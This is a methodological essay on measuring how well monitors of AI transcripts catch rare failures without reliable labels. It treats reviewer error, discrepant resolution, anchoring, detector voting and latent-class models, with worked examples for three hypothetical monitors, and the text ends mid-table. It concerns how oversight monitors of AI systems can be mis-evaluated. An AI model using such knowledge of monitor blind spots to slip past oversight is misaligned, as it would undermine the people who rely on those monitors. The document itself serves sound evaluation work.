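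A's recall would appear to be about 9%, C's 8% and B's 7%. The order is still right, but the gaps are less than one percentage point, and the company couldn't afford a sample large enough to detect them. A reviewer who recognises 80% of failures would have to clear about 99.9% of harmless transcripts for 90% of the failure labels to be correct.

The same reviewer does much better on the pool of A and B, which contains 70 failures and 50 harmless transcripts. The reviewer correctly labels 56 of the failures and mislabels two or three of the harmless transcripts, so 96% of the transcripts labeled as failures are real failures. A's recall on this pool appears to be 85% and B's 72%, almost the same as with perfect review. Measured precision falls more, from 67% to 55% for A and from 56% to 47% for B, because failures the reviewer misses count as false alarms.

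More reviewers help, though how much depends on the rule for combining their answers:

| Who has to call it a failure | Share of failures labelled as such | Share of failure labels that are real, random sample | Share of failure labels that are real, pool of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 14% | 96% |
| Both of two reviewers | 64% | 72% | over 99% |
| Two of three reviewers | 90% | 56% | 99% |

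The last row also applies to two reviewers and an adjudicator who is no more accurate than they are. The adjudicator would have to read about 970 of every 10,000 randomly chosen transcripts, but only 27 of the 120 in the pool. All these figures assume that the reviewers make mistakes independently, which is optimistic because all three could miss the same well-disguised failure.

Simple agreement between reviewers is a poor guide to their reliability when failures are rare, because two people who call nearly everything harmless will agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement and divides the result by the most that could remain:

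kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In Adeniji and colleagues' study, a detector that reports whether an agent re-checked its calculation agreed with a human reviewer on 67 of 81 traces (records of an agent's steps), or 83%. But the reviewer found a re-check in only six traces, so a detector that never reported one would have agreed on the other 75. The agreement expected by chance was 76%, so kappa was (83 − 76)/(100 − 76), or 0.29.

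Kappa depends on prevalence too, as the FDA points out. Two of the company's imperfect reviewers would agree on 90% of a random sample, with a kappa of 0.10. On the pool of A and B, they would agree on only 77% of the transcripts, but with a kappa of 0.55. The reviewers are equally skilled in both cases, so the company can't compare kappas from different kinds of samples.

Reviewers' mistakes usually don't change the ranking if they affect all the monitors equally, but they are more likely to if they affect one monitor more than the others. C catches many failures that A and B miss, and human reviewers may miss them too. If reviewers overlook six of the 25 failures that only C caught, C's catches drop from 55 to 49 and it falls behind B. Blind review or a second reader may not prevent this, so the company might need reviewers with different expertise.

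### Reviewing only the disagreements

Monitors A and B give the same answer on 9,940 of the 10,000 transcripts. It seems natural to trust them there and have people read only the 60 on which they differ, which takes five hours instead of the ten needed for the whole pool. Medical researchers call this discrepant resolution or discrepant analysis. Even if the reviewers make no mistakes, the result is wrong:

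| Transcripts | Number | What the company does | Labelled as failures | Real failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both A and B flag | 60 | Accepts as failures | 60 | 40 |
| Only A flags | 30 | Reviews | 20 | 20 |
| Only B flags | 30 | Reviews | 10 | 10 |
| Neither flags | 9,880 | Accepts as harmless | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 90 | 100 |

A appears to catch 80 of 90 failures and B 70 of 90, so their recalls appear to be 89% and 78% instead of 60% and 50%. Their precision also appears to be 89% and 78%, since each monitor flags 90 transcripts. The 20 false alarms that A and B share count as catches, and the 30 failures that both missed are not counted.

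The reviewers' judgment contributes little to these high scores. If reviewers tossed a coin for each disagreement, they would label as failures about 15 of the 30 cases that only A flagged and about 15 of the 30 that only B flagged, and both monitors would appear to have a recall of 83%. C, a new monitor whose flags were not used to create the labels, would score 33%, because it flagged only 30 of the 90 supposed failures.

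The disagreements do show which monitor is better. A and B catch the same number of failures among the transcripts that both flag, so they differ only on the 60 that the reviewers read. Failures make up 20 of the 30 transcripts that only A flags and 10 of the 30 that only B flags. The company can correctly conclude that A catches exactly ten more failures than B and raises exactly ten fewer false alarms. But it can't tell whether A catches 80 failures and B 70, or A 30 and B 20.

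### The dispute in medicine

Medical researchers argued about discrepant resolution when they evaluated DNA-amplification tests for infections such as chlamydia. The established reference was cell culture, which misses some infections, so a new test that found them seemed to raise false alarms. Laboratories therefore ran a further test on samples that were positive on the new test but negative in culture, and if that test was also positive, they reclassified the person as infected.

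Critics objected that only some people got the further test. *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates* (1998) partly defended the practice, finding that the bias in the new test's estimated specificity was small, and generally smaller than when culture alone served as the reference. But the accuracy of the estimated sensitivity, the medical term for recall, depended critically on whether culture ever gave false positives.

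For example, suppose 500 of 10,000 people are infected. Culture finds 400 of them and gives no false positives. The new test finds 450, including 90 of the 100 that culture misses, and wrongly reports 95 of the 9,500 uninfected people as infected. Its true recall is 90% and its true specificity is 99%.

With culture as the reference, the 90 infections that only the new test found look like false alarms, and the new test's specificity appears to be 98.1%. Giving a perfect third test to the 185 people with a positive new test and a negative culture corrects the specificity to 99.0%. The new test's recall then appears to be 92%, which is slightly too high because the ten infections that both tests missed are not counted.

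Now suppose culture gives a false positive for 1% of uninfected people, which is 95 people. Nobody retests them, because the further test is only for people with a negative culture. The new test is correctly negative for about 94 of them, but each of these results counts as a missed infection. The new test's recall therefore appears to be 77%, and the bias now lowers the estimate instead of raising it.

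Hadgu (1999), in *Discrepant analysis*, rejected the defence and used a published example to show that the method could substantially overestimate both recall and specificity. Hadgu's more basic objection was that a new test should not help decide who has the disease, but in discrepant analysis its results help determine who gets retested. This is a form of incorporation bias, which Kohn, Carpenter and Newman list among the five main kinds of bias in studies of test accuracy. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* also finds that the method usually makes a test look better than it is.

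For rare failures, even a small bias in specificity can mean a large error in the number of false alarms. When the company reviews only the disagreements between A and B, A's specificity appears to be 99.9% instead of 99.7%, so the company thinks A has ten false alarms when it has 30.

The FDA advised against the method in its 2007 guidance, calling it "a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of an imperfect reference. In the guidance's example, a new test and an older, imperfect one agree on 211 of 220 people, or 95.9%. A trusted reference test agrees with the new test on eight of the nine disagreements. Correcting the older test's results in those eight cases raises agreement to 219 of 220, or 99.5%. But both tests are wrong about seven of the people on whom they agree, six of whom have the condition. The corrected table therefore gives the new test a recall of 45 out of 46, or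 98%, when its real recall is 44 out of 51, or 86%.

The FDA accepts a design that applies the trusted test to all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, as long as the analysis accounts for the sampling. The company would therefore also read, for example, 20 of the 60 transcripts that both A and B flagged. This would take under two hours and turn up about seven false alarms, enough to show that agreement between A and B is far from proof of a failure. The company would also need to sample the 9,880 transcripts that neither flagged, but the 30 failures among them are much harder to find.

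Published test evaluations still handle disagreements differently. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that agreement on positive results "improved to 95.3%" after the researchers investigated 62 disagreements, 34 of which remained unresolved. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also describes further tests on disagreements but leaves its performance figures unchanged, which is closer to the FDA's advice. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, says that researchers typically advise against discrepant analysis, though some have proposed modified versions.

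Reviewing only the disagreements can work if the evaluator has reliable information about the rest. *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* compares an updated model with the one it replaces. Experts judged only 307 of 4,302 episodes, and the study combined their decisions with other estimates. It estimated the updated model's specificity at 87.5% and its recall at 99.1%, compared with 88.9% and 99.1% in a separate validation. The confidence interval for specificity was wider than in the validation because many of the inputs were uncertain.

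The company could do something similar if it already knew from an earlier study that 60 of A's 90 flags were real failures. Of these, 20 were flagged only by A, so the other 40 must be among the flags A and B share. B alone flagged another 10 failures, so 50 of B's flags are real failures. This would give the correct precision for both monitors without anyone reading the shared flags, but an outdated figure for A would make B's wrong as well.

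### When reviewers see the detector's verdict

Showing reviewers what a detector found saves time, and several recent AI projects have done so. But reviewers may anchor on the detector's answer, meaning they start from it and don't move far enough away. Their labels then partly repeat the detector's output, which makes the labels circular even though a person gave them.

In the main human review by Adeniji and colleagues, one of the authors checked 90 of 180 traces with the automatic labels visible. For 67 of them, the reviewer confirmed all the labels in one step instead of answering each question separately. The reviewer had also picked the traces, partly by looking at the detectors' flags. The researchers acknowledge that the one-step confirmations favour agreement, and later gave 40 randomly chosen traces to two annotators who saw no labels:

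| What the detector reports | Agreement, labels visible | Agreement, blind annotator 1 | Agreement, blind annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final answer is correct | 67 of 67 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| The agent recovered from a calculator error | 19 of 19 | 17 of 20 | 17 of 18 |
| The agent re-checked its calculation | 67 of 81 (83%) | 31 of 40 (78%) | 27 of 40 (68%) |

It is easy to check whether an answer is correct, and on that question it made no difference whether the reviewer saw the detector's labels. On the other two questions, the detectors did somewhat worse under blind review, as one would expect if the visible labels had swayed the reviewer. But the people and the traces were different too, and the researchers had revised the recovery detector after the first round of visible review, so the gap isn't a measurement of anchoring. Blind review removed the detector's influence,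 but the question about re-checking was still hard to answer, and the blind annotators agreed on only 30 of 40 traces, with a kappa of 0.29.

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, combined visible verdicts with discrepant resolution. They asked two language models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find hallucinations in news summaries that already had human labels. If both models agreed with the human label, the researchers accepted it as true. Otherwise, two of the researchers reviewed the summary. They could see the human label, each model's written reason, and the exact text of any words the model objected to.

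The researchers reviewed all 41 summaries without three-way agreement in the smaller dataset of 235, and the first 100 of 242 in the larger one. When both models contradicted the existing label, the adjudicators sided with the models 71% of the time in the smaller dataset and 87% in the larger one. Correcting the labels in the smaller dataset raised GPT-5 Mini's accuracy from 86% to 90% and Gemini's from 88% to 96%.

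The models may well have been right in many of these cases. But the adjudicators saw arguments only for the models' labels, and nobody judged the same summaries without those arguments. Atasoy and colleagues themselves suggest that the models' reasons can meaningfully influence adjudicators. Nobody rechecked the 194 summaries with three-way agreement in the smaller dataset, so any error that the models shared with the original annotators still counts as a correct answer.

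If the two adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, the researchers took a majority vote of five labels: one from each adjudicator, one from each of the two models under test, and the original. The adjudicators' votes cancel out, so if the two models agree, they outvote the original label. This can have affected at most five labels in the smaller dataset and 17 of the 100 reviewed in the larger one, because the adjudicators initially agreed on the rest. It is still a strange way to settle the hardest cases, since the models' own answers can determine whether they are marked correct.

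*A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* limits this problem by using detectors only to propose the evidence that a good diagnosis should mention, not to identify the injected faults. Three engineers check these proposals, but they all see the same ones, so their agreement is weaker support than three separate searches would be. The paper acknowledges that an agent gets too little credit if it reaches the right diagnosis from evidence that nobody listed. Evidence of this kind affects 10% of the score in one of the two datasets and up to 30% in the other.

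None of these three studies had people judge the same cases with and without the machine's verdict, so they can't show how strong anchoring is. Anchoring can change a ranking without being very strong. Suppose the company's reviewers see A's flags, read all 180 flagged transcripts and judge perfectly, except that they accept half of A's 30 false alarms as failures. On average, B will also have flagged ten of those 15. The reference set now has 110 supposed failures instead of 95. A's recall appears to be 68%, B's 55% and C's 50%, so B has overtaken C. If the reviewers accepted only a quarter of A's false alarms, B and C would be about level.

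The company can measure this before it decides how to run its reviews. It could have two people read each of the 90 transcripts that A flagged, choosing at random each time which person sees the flag. Reviewers who behaved as in the example would mark about 75 of the transcripts as failures when they saw the flag and 60 when they didn't. To rank the monitors, the company would then use only the labels that reviewers gave without seeing the flag.

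## Using a vote among the detectors as the label

Reading all 10,000 transcripts would take the company more than 800 hours, but its three monitors have already processed them all. The company could therefore use a vote, counting a transcript as a failure if enough monitors flag it. Majority voting requires flags from more than half of the monitors, while threshold voting lets the evaluator choose the number. A vote costs almost nothing, covers every case, and can be repeated each day on new traffic. It also seems fairer than using A's flags as the labels, since the labels don't depend on a single monitor.

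With three monitors, there are three possible thresholds:

| Flags needed | Transcripts labelled as failures | Real failures among them | A's recall | B's recall | C's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 180 | 95 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| At least two | 66 | 46 | 97% | 94% | 45% |
| All three | 24 | 24 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The majority rule labels a case as a failure when at least two of the three monitors flag it, which gives 66 failures. Of these, 20 are false alarms that A and B share. The rule also labels 54 real failures as harmless. With these labels, B, the worst monitor, appears to have more than twice the recall of C, the second best. The precision estimates are no more reliable, at 71% for A, 69% for B and 33% for C.

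The monitors tie under the other two thresholds. If one flag is enough to label a transcript as a failure, each monitor catches 90 of the 180 labelled failures. If all three monitors have to agree, the 24 transcripts labelled as failures are all real failures, but the other 76 real failures are labelled harmless. Every monitor flagged all 24, so these labels can't distinguish between the monitors.

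### What a vote measures

A monitor disagrees with the majority of three only when the other two both give the opposite answer. The company can count these cases from the flags alone. If d(A,B) is the number of transcripts on which A and B differ, then:

A's apparent mistakes = (d(A,B) + d(A,C) − d(B,C)) / 2

Detectors A and B disagree on 60 transcripts, A and C on 124, and B and C on 128. Measured against the majority vote, A therefore appears to make 28 mistakes, B 32 and C 96. They actually make 70, 90 and 80 mistakes, counting both missed failures and false alarms.

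The true labels don't appear in the formula, so the result would be the same if all 10,000 transcripts were harmless. The vote measures how closely each monitor agrees with the other two. C's 25 catches that neither other monitor made count against it as much as its 35 false alarms.

Leaving out a monitor's own vote when scoring it would not fully fix this. A would catch 24 of the 26 transcripts that B and C both flagged, or 92%, and B would catch 24 of the 28 that A and C both flagged, or 86%. But C's labels would still be the 60 transcripts that A and B both flagged, including their 20 shared false alarms, so C would catch only 24 of the 60, or 40%.

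The result also depends on which detectors vote. Suppose the company adds an exact copy of B and requires three flags out of four. B's recall is now 100%, A's 97% and C's 42%. If it adds a copy of C instead, C's recall is 100%, A's 93% and B's 87%. Exact copies are an extreme case, but two monitors built on the same language model, or trained on the same examples, could have a similar effect.

Votes work much better under conditional independence, meaning that among cases with the same true label, one detector's errors don't help predict another's. If the company's monitors had the same recalls and false-alarm rates as before but made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would label about 58 transcripts as failures on average, and nearly all of them would be real failures. A's recall would appear to be 81%, C's 76% and B's 71%, which are all too high but rank the monitors correctly.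 Weighted votes and statistical models of agreement can make better use of the same flags, but they also need some assumption about shared errors.

### Ranking search engines by popularity

Soboroff, Nicholas and Cahan (2001), in *Ranking Retrieval Systems without Relevance Judgments*, used random labels instead of a vote. They pooled the top documents from all the competing search systems, labeled a random selection of the pool as relevant, and scored the systems against those labels. The resulting rankings correlated with the official TREC rankings, which were based on the judgments of people who had read the documents.

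Random labels can produce a sensible ranking because some documents are more likely to be selected than others. In one version of the method, a document enters the pool once for every system that returned it. Sakai (2010) adopted this version because it ranks systems more accurately. If the company did the same, its pool would contain 270 flags on 180 transcripts. Transcripts that A flagged would account for 178 of the flags (66%), those that B flagged for 176 (65%), and those that C flagged for 144 (53%). These percentages are the chances that a random draw picks a transcript each detector flagged, and they rank the detectors in the same order as the majority vote.

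Aslam and Savell suspected that the method rewarded systems for resembling one another, and tested this in *On the Effectiveness of Evaluating Retrieval Systems* (2003). They used a crude measure of similarity between two systems, the number of documents that both returned divided by the number that either returned, and ranked the systems by their average similarity to all the others. For the company's monitors, the same calculation gives averages of 0.34 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.18 for C.

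Aslam and Savell compared the two methods with each other and with the official results of five TREC workshops. The table gives Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

| Workshop | Similarity and official ranking | Random labels and official ranking | Similarity and random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-3 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
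| TREC-5 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| TREC-6 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| TREC-7 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| TREC-8 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.82 |

The two methods agree with each other far better than either agrees with the official ranking. Aslam and Savell conclude that both measure "popularity" instead of "performance". Popularity still carries some information about performance, because most systems are designed to find relevant documents. A tau of 0.4 means that 70% of pairs of systems are in the right order, compared with 50% by chance.

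The errors are concentrated among the best systems, which the random labels consistently placed among the poor ones. Aslam and Savell say that every method they had encountered for evaluating systems without judgments did the same, and they explain that the best systems do something significantly different from the rest. Popularity is therefore a bad way to choose the best detector. An evaluator might use it to weed out a few hopeless ones, but even that might be risky, since an excellent detector and a broken one can both be unpopular.

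The random labels are also difficult to use in practice. Makary (2017), in *Using supervised machine learning to automatically build relevance judgments*, points out that the method requires the mean and standard deviation of the number of relevant documents, which an evaluator normally doesn't know.

### Labelling internet traffic with four detectors

Researchers have also published voting labels as reference data. In *Increasing Reliability in Network Traffic Anomaly Detection*, Fontugne (2011) says that such data for internet traffic should be public, contain real traffic with examples of every kind of anomaly, and be updated regularly. He argues that no such data existed because nobody had a detector reliable enough to produce it. He therefore combined four detectors that work on different principles and used the result to label ten years of traffic from the MAWI archive, a public collection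 of recordings from an internet link. *MAWILab* (Fontugne and colleagues, 2010) presents these labels.

Before the detectors can vote, someone has to work out which alarms refer to the same event. One detector may report a whole internet address and another a single connection from it. Fontugne, Borgnat and colleagues, in *Adding rigor to the comparison of anomaly detector outputs*, solve this with a graph:

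1. Each alarm becomes a node in the graph.
2. The program finds the packets, or small units of data, that match each alarm, and draws an edge between any two alarms that share packets.
3. Each edge gets a weight, which is the number of shared packets divided by the number of packets in the smaller alarm.
4. The Louvain algorithm, a standard method for finding tightly connected parts of a graph, sorts the alarms into communities.

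*MAWILab* then applies a combination rule to the grouped alarms, to decide which to accept as anomalies and which to reject.

The weight in the third step works well for alarms of different sizes. Suppose one alarm covers 1,000 packets from an address and another covers a connection made up of 50 of those packets. The weight is 50/50, or 1, so the program treats the alarms as closely related. Aslam and Savell's measure would give 50/1,000, or 0.05.

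*MAWILab* compares four combination rules, none of which needs labelled examples. The best uses dimensionality reduction, which condenses many measurements into a few that preserve most of the differences between cases. With this rule, the combination found twice as many anomalies as the most accurate single detector and rejected many of the detectors' false alarms. Because there are no true labels to check this result against, the thesis uses heuristics, or rules of thumb for recognising suspicious traffic. These probably work best for known attacks.

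Even if the result is right and the combination is a better detector than any of its members, that doesn't make it a fair reference for comparing them. Detectors that work on different principles can still miss the same attacks, although *MAWILab* describes the four detectors as diverse and independent. Fontugne himself notes that several statistical detectors ignore small flows of traffic, while sophisticated attacks often spread over many computers that each send very little. All such detectors also work poorly during a large outbreak, when the attack traffic distorts their model of what is normal. If all the detectors miss an attack, the combined labels will list it as normal traffic.

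This matters most for detectors developed after the vote. *Hunting attacks in the dark* tests a new detector on six years of traffic from a link between Japan and the United States, using *MAWILab*'s labels as the ground truth. As with C and the pool of A and B, any attack that only the new detector finds counts as a false alarm. *MAWILab* partly allows for this because it was designed to include new detectors' results over time. But adding detectors to the vote changes the labels, so the same detector could get different scores from different versions of the labels.

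### Antivirus votes

Malware researchers can use the many commercial antivirus programs as voters. To test a method that sorts malware into families, they typically collect the family names that several of these programs give each sample and build a reference set from the samples on which a majority agrees. Often there is no majority, partly because the companies use different names for the same family, and the sample is left out.

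In *On challenges in evaluating malware clustering*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2010) suspected that this selection makes new methods look more accurate than they are, because samples on which most antivirus programs agree may be the easy ones. To test this, they took plagiarism-detection algorithms, which were designed without considering how malware authors disguise their code, and ran them on the samples from an earlier study. If these algorithms also did well, the samples were probably easy. The researchers then repeated the test on a new set of malware.

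The two tests gave "conflicting signals", so the suspicion remains plausible but unproven. While looking for the reason, the researchers also found that high accuracy means less when the families differ greatly in size. If 90 of 100 samples belong to one family, a method that puts every sample in a single group is right about 90 of them.

The company can see the danger of easy cases in its own data. If it keeps only the transcripts on which all three monitors agree, 9,844 remain, and only five of their labels are wrong. But a new monitor that caught only the 24 most obvious failures would score 100% recall on this set, although it would miss 76 of the 100 real failures.

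Another weakness of antivirus votes is that the programs' makers may not care much about which family a piece of malware belongs to. *An Analysis of Android Malware* finds inconsistent and generic family names even among the leading programs, and suggests that their makers concentrate on detecting malware, not on classifying it. A majority vote on the family name can be wrong even if every program is very good at detecting malware.

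### Choosing the most central model

The best argument for using agreement is that there is only one truth, so detectors close to it must also be close to one another. Goswami, Challu and colleagues (2023) tested this argument under the name "model centrality" in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Time-Series Anomaly Detection*. Each detector gives an anomaly score to every point in a time series, such as a heart recording. The distance between two detectors is the number of pairs of points they rank in opposite order. The most central detector has the smallest average distance to its nearest neighbours (one, three or five of them).

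The researchers trained 19 versions of five detection methods and applied them to ten datasets with known anomalies. They used centrality to choose one version for each dataset without looking at the labels, and did the same with prediction error and with injected anomalies. They then compared the chosen version's true performance with that of a version picked at random, and with that of the version that did best on a labelled fifth of the data. The table counts the datasets on which the difference was statistically significant:

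| How the version was chosen | Better than random choice | Worse than random choice | Better than labelling a fifth | Worse than labelling a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality, one neighbour | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Centrality, three neighbours | 0 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Centrality, five neighbours | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Prediction error (mean squared) | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Injected anomalies ("cutoff" type) | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

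Goswami and colleagues report that some of their substitutes for labels correlate highly with true performance, but centrality clearly isn't a good one. With one or three neighbours, choosing a detector by centrality was worse than choosing one at random on seven of ten datasets. They think this is most likely because bad detectors resembled one another. Centrality did better with five neighbours, which fits this explanation. Each method had only three or four versions, so up to three of a detector's close neighbours could be other versions of the same method. With five neighbours, a detector also had to be close to a different method to count as central.

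Voting worked better among methods for choosing a detector than among the detectors themselves. In a Borda vote, each method ranks all N detectors and gives N − r points to the one in place r. Goswami and colleagues prove that if M such rankings are independent and each is better than chance, the probability that the vote puts two detectors in the wrong order is at most 2 exp(−Mε²/2). Here ε is a lower limit on how often each ranking gets the pair right minus how often it gets it wrong. For example, 20 rankings that are each right 80% of the time have an ε of 0.6, which limits the probability of a wrong order to about 5%.

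On three of the ten datasets, a plain Borda vote among rankings from five kinds of injected anomaly was significantly worse than labelling a fifth of the data. A refined rule, which uses only the ranking that agrees most with the other four, was never significantly worse. This supports using closeness to the majority, but the researchers had already used true labels to pick five good rankings. In a smaller test on six datasets that included all the rankings, even those from centrality, the refined rule was worse than labelling on three datasets and worse than random choice on one.

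*TSB-AutoAD* (Liu, Lee and Paparrizos, 2025), a much larger evaluation, supports this caution. It tested 70 variants of 20 automated methods, including model centrality, on time series from nine domains. More than half of the variants did no better than choosing a detector at random, and only 10% beat the common practice of labelling part of the data and using the detector that does best on it. Combining the anomaly scores of all the candidate detectors worked well but took a lot of computing. As with *MAWILab*, combining detectors' outputs seems more useful for finding anomalies than for judging which detector is best.

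Idan (2024), in *Towards Unsupervised Validation of Anomaly-Detection Models*, is more optimistic, claiming that a suitable majority can evaluate detectors about as well as true labels can. The voters have to agree broadly on the most abnormal cases but disagree about the exact order of unremarkable ones. Idan reasons that such detectors have found the same anomalies in different ways, so their individual errors should cancel out. On ten public datasets, Idan found that groups of detectors that met both conditions worked well, while groups that met only one gave poor and unstable results.

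This is probably the best case for a voting label, but it has two weaknesses. Idan acknowledges that without true labels nobody can check directly whether errors are independent, so the two conditions are only a substitute. Idan also redefined the "unremarkable" cases after disappointing results on some datasets, which makes it harder to know how well the rule would work on new ones. For the company, the first condition favours A and B, which agree on 60 of their 90 flags. Their disagreement about ordinary transcripts wouldn't reveal that 20 of those 60 are false alarms.

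### Agreement as a reason to look

A company can use agreement among detectors without treating it as a label. In August 2026, *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* described how researchers used agreement this way with photographs of metal parts at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Inspectors had already sorted the parts into good and defective, and 19 detectors learned what is normal from photographs of the good ones. The detectors did worse than they usually do on cleaner data, and the researchers wondered whether some of the "good" photographs had caused this.

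The researchers ran every detector on the photographs it had learned from. If six or more detectors flagged a photograph as abnormal, it went on a list for expert review. They chose six to require support from more than one family of detectors and to keep the list short enough for busy experts.

The researchers also tried removing all the listed photographs and retraining the detectors, which amounts to trusting the vote. They measured the effect with macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall and gives good and defective parts equal weight. A detector called PatchCore improved from 0.50 to 0.76 on one group of parts, while another, CFlow, fell from 0.72 to 0.31 on a different group. The removal changed which detector came first in all three groups. The test sets contained only about 50 to 60 photographs each, so some of these changes may be due to chance, but the researchers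 concluded that the listed photographs need selective review and shouldn't all be removed.

The company could use its majority vote in the same way to decide what reviewers read first. The 66 transcripts with two or more flags take five and a half hours to read, and 70% of them are failures, compared with 43% of the 114 transcripts with a single flag. But reviewers would also have to read the single-flag transcripts before the company ranked its monitors. If they stopped after the first 66 and made no mistakes, they would confirm 46 failures, of which A caught 96%, B 91% and C 65%. Their review would have removed the 20 shared false alarms, but C would still be last, because 25 of the failures it caught are in the transcripts that nobody had read.

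## Estimating accuracy from agreement with a statistical model

A majority vote gives every monitor the same weight, however often it is wrong. The company could instead use the flags to estimate each monitor's recall and false-alarm rate, along with the probability that each transcript is a failure. The usual tool is a latent-class model, which sorts cases into hidden classes (here, failures and harmless transcripts). Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to fit such a model when nobody knows the true answers. They applied the method to five anaesthetists' ratings of the same patients' fitness for surgery.

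### Why three monitors can be enough

The basic model assumes conditional independence. Let p be the prevalence, r a monitor's recall and f its false-alarm rate. The probability that A and B flag a transcript and C doesn't is then

p × r(A) × r(B) × (1 − r(C)) + (1 − p) × f(A) × f(B) × (1 − f(C))

The part before the plus sign covers failures, and the part after it covers harmless transcripts. Each of the other seven patterns of flags has a similar formula. Multiplying together the probabilities of the patterns for all 10,000 transcripts gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the company's actual flags for given values of p, r and f. Fitting the model means finding the values that maximize the likelihood.

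This only works if there are at least as many independent counts as unknowns. Three monitors have seven unknowns: the prevalence, three recalls and three false-alarm rates. They produce eight patterns of flags, but the eight counts must add up to 10,000, so only seven are free to vary. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, compare the numbers for different numbers of observers:

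| Monitors | Unknowns | Free counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

With two monitors, many different sets of error rates fit the flags equally well. *Comparative diagnostic evaluation of real-time PCR and culture for detecting pathogens* had this problem with two tests for infected wounds. The estimates changed with the starting values, so the researchers didn't interpret them and relied on a model that included a third test.

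In 1980, Hui and Walter proposed making do with two tests by using them in two populations with different prevalences. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, there are six unknowns and six free counts. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) discusses an application to judges and juries in burglary and car theft trials. The estimated probability that a judge would convict an innocent defendant was 0%, but its standard error was 40 percentage points, so the estimate is nearly useless. Spencer also doubts that error rates are constant, because trials differ in difficulty and strength of evidence.

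Even with three monitors, one ambiguity remains, because the formulas give the same probabilities if "failure" and "harmless" trade places. For example, a solution with a prevalence of 1%, a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 0.3% fits the flags exactly as well as one with a prevalence of 99%, a recall of 0.3% and a false-alarm rate of 60%. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, suggest choosing between them by assuming that most detectors do better than chance.

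### The EM algorithm

Dawid and Skene fitted their model with the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the error rates:

1. Start with a guess at the labels, usually the majority vote.
2. Calculate the prevalence and each monitor's recall and false-alarm rate as if these labels were correct.
3. Use those rates to calculate the probability that each transcript is a failure, given which monitors flagged it.
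4. Recalculate the rates from these probabilities. A transcript with a 30% probability counts as 0.3 of a failure and 0.7 of a harmless transcript.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

If the company starts from the majority vote, step 3 initially assigns an 8% probability of being a failure to each of the 26 transcripts that only A flagged. This probability rises to 22% by the time the numbers settle. The 60 transcripts that only C flagged each end up at 0.5%, although 25 of them are failures.

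Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure", because no round can lower the likelihood. But Parisi and colleagues point out that it often stops at a local maximum, a set of values that no small change would improve, even though a better set exists. They found that a majority vote can be a poor starting point.

### Estimating accuracy from overlaps

There is a quicker way to see what the model does with the flags. Let J be a monitor's recall minus its false-alarm rate, so that J is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0 for one that flags at random. The covariance of two monitors is the share of transcripts that both flag, minus the share that both would flag by chance if their flags were unrelated. Parisi and colleagues prove that if the monitors are conditionally independent, then

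Cov(A,B) = p(1 − p) × J(A) × J(B)

The formula makes sense because independent monitors agree more often than chance only to the extent that both respond to the true label. The unknown p(1 − p) appears in every covariance and cancels when we divide one by another:

J(A) / J(C) = Cov(A,B) / Cov(B,C)

The company can therefore compare A with C by how much each overlaps with B. With more than three monitors, Parisi and colleagues put all the covariances in a table and find the J values whose products best reproduce it (the table's leading eigenvector).

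In simulations, 100 detectors labelled 600 cases. The detector with the highest estimated accuracy was the most accurate at least 80% of the time, even when a third of the detectors had colluded to promote a different set of labels. But half of the cases were positive, which makes estimation much easier than when positives are rare.

For the company's monitors, the calculation goes badly wrong. Each monitor flags 0.9% of transcripts, so two unrelated monitors would share about 0.8 flags out of 10,000:

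| Monitors | Shared flags | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60 | 0.00592 |
| A and C | 28 | 0.00272 |
| B and C | 26 | 0.00252 |

J(A)/J(C) therefore appears to be 0.00592/0.00252, or 2.35, and J(B)/J(C) appears to be 0.00592/0.00272, or 2.18. The true ratios are 1.09 and 0.91, so B looks more than twice as good as C when it is actually worse.

The 24 transcripts that all three monitors flagged provide the remaining information, the prevalence. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, worked out a direct solution for three tests. It uses the three-way covariance T, which is the average product of the three monitors' deviations from their usual flag rates:

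V = T / √(Cov(A,B) × Cov(A,C) × Cov(B,C))

p(1 − p) = 1 / (V² + 4)

Pepe and Janes say they have no intuitive explanation for why the prevalence depends only on V. One explanation is that, under independence, V equals the skewness of the true label, a measure of lopsidedness that increases as failures become rarer. The company's V is 11.4, which gives a prevalence of 0.75%, or 75 failures. The full solution is:

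| Monitor | Estimated recall | True recall | Estimated precision | True precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 60% | 77% | 67% |
| B | 86% | 50% | 72% | 56% |
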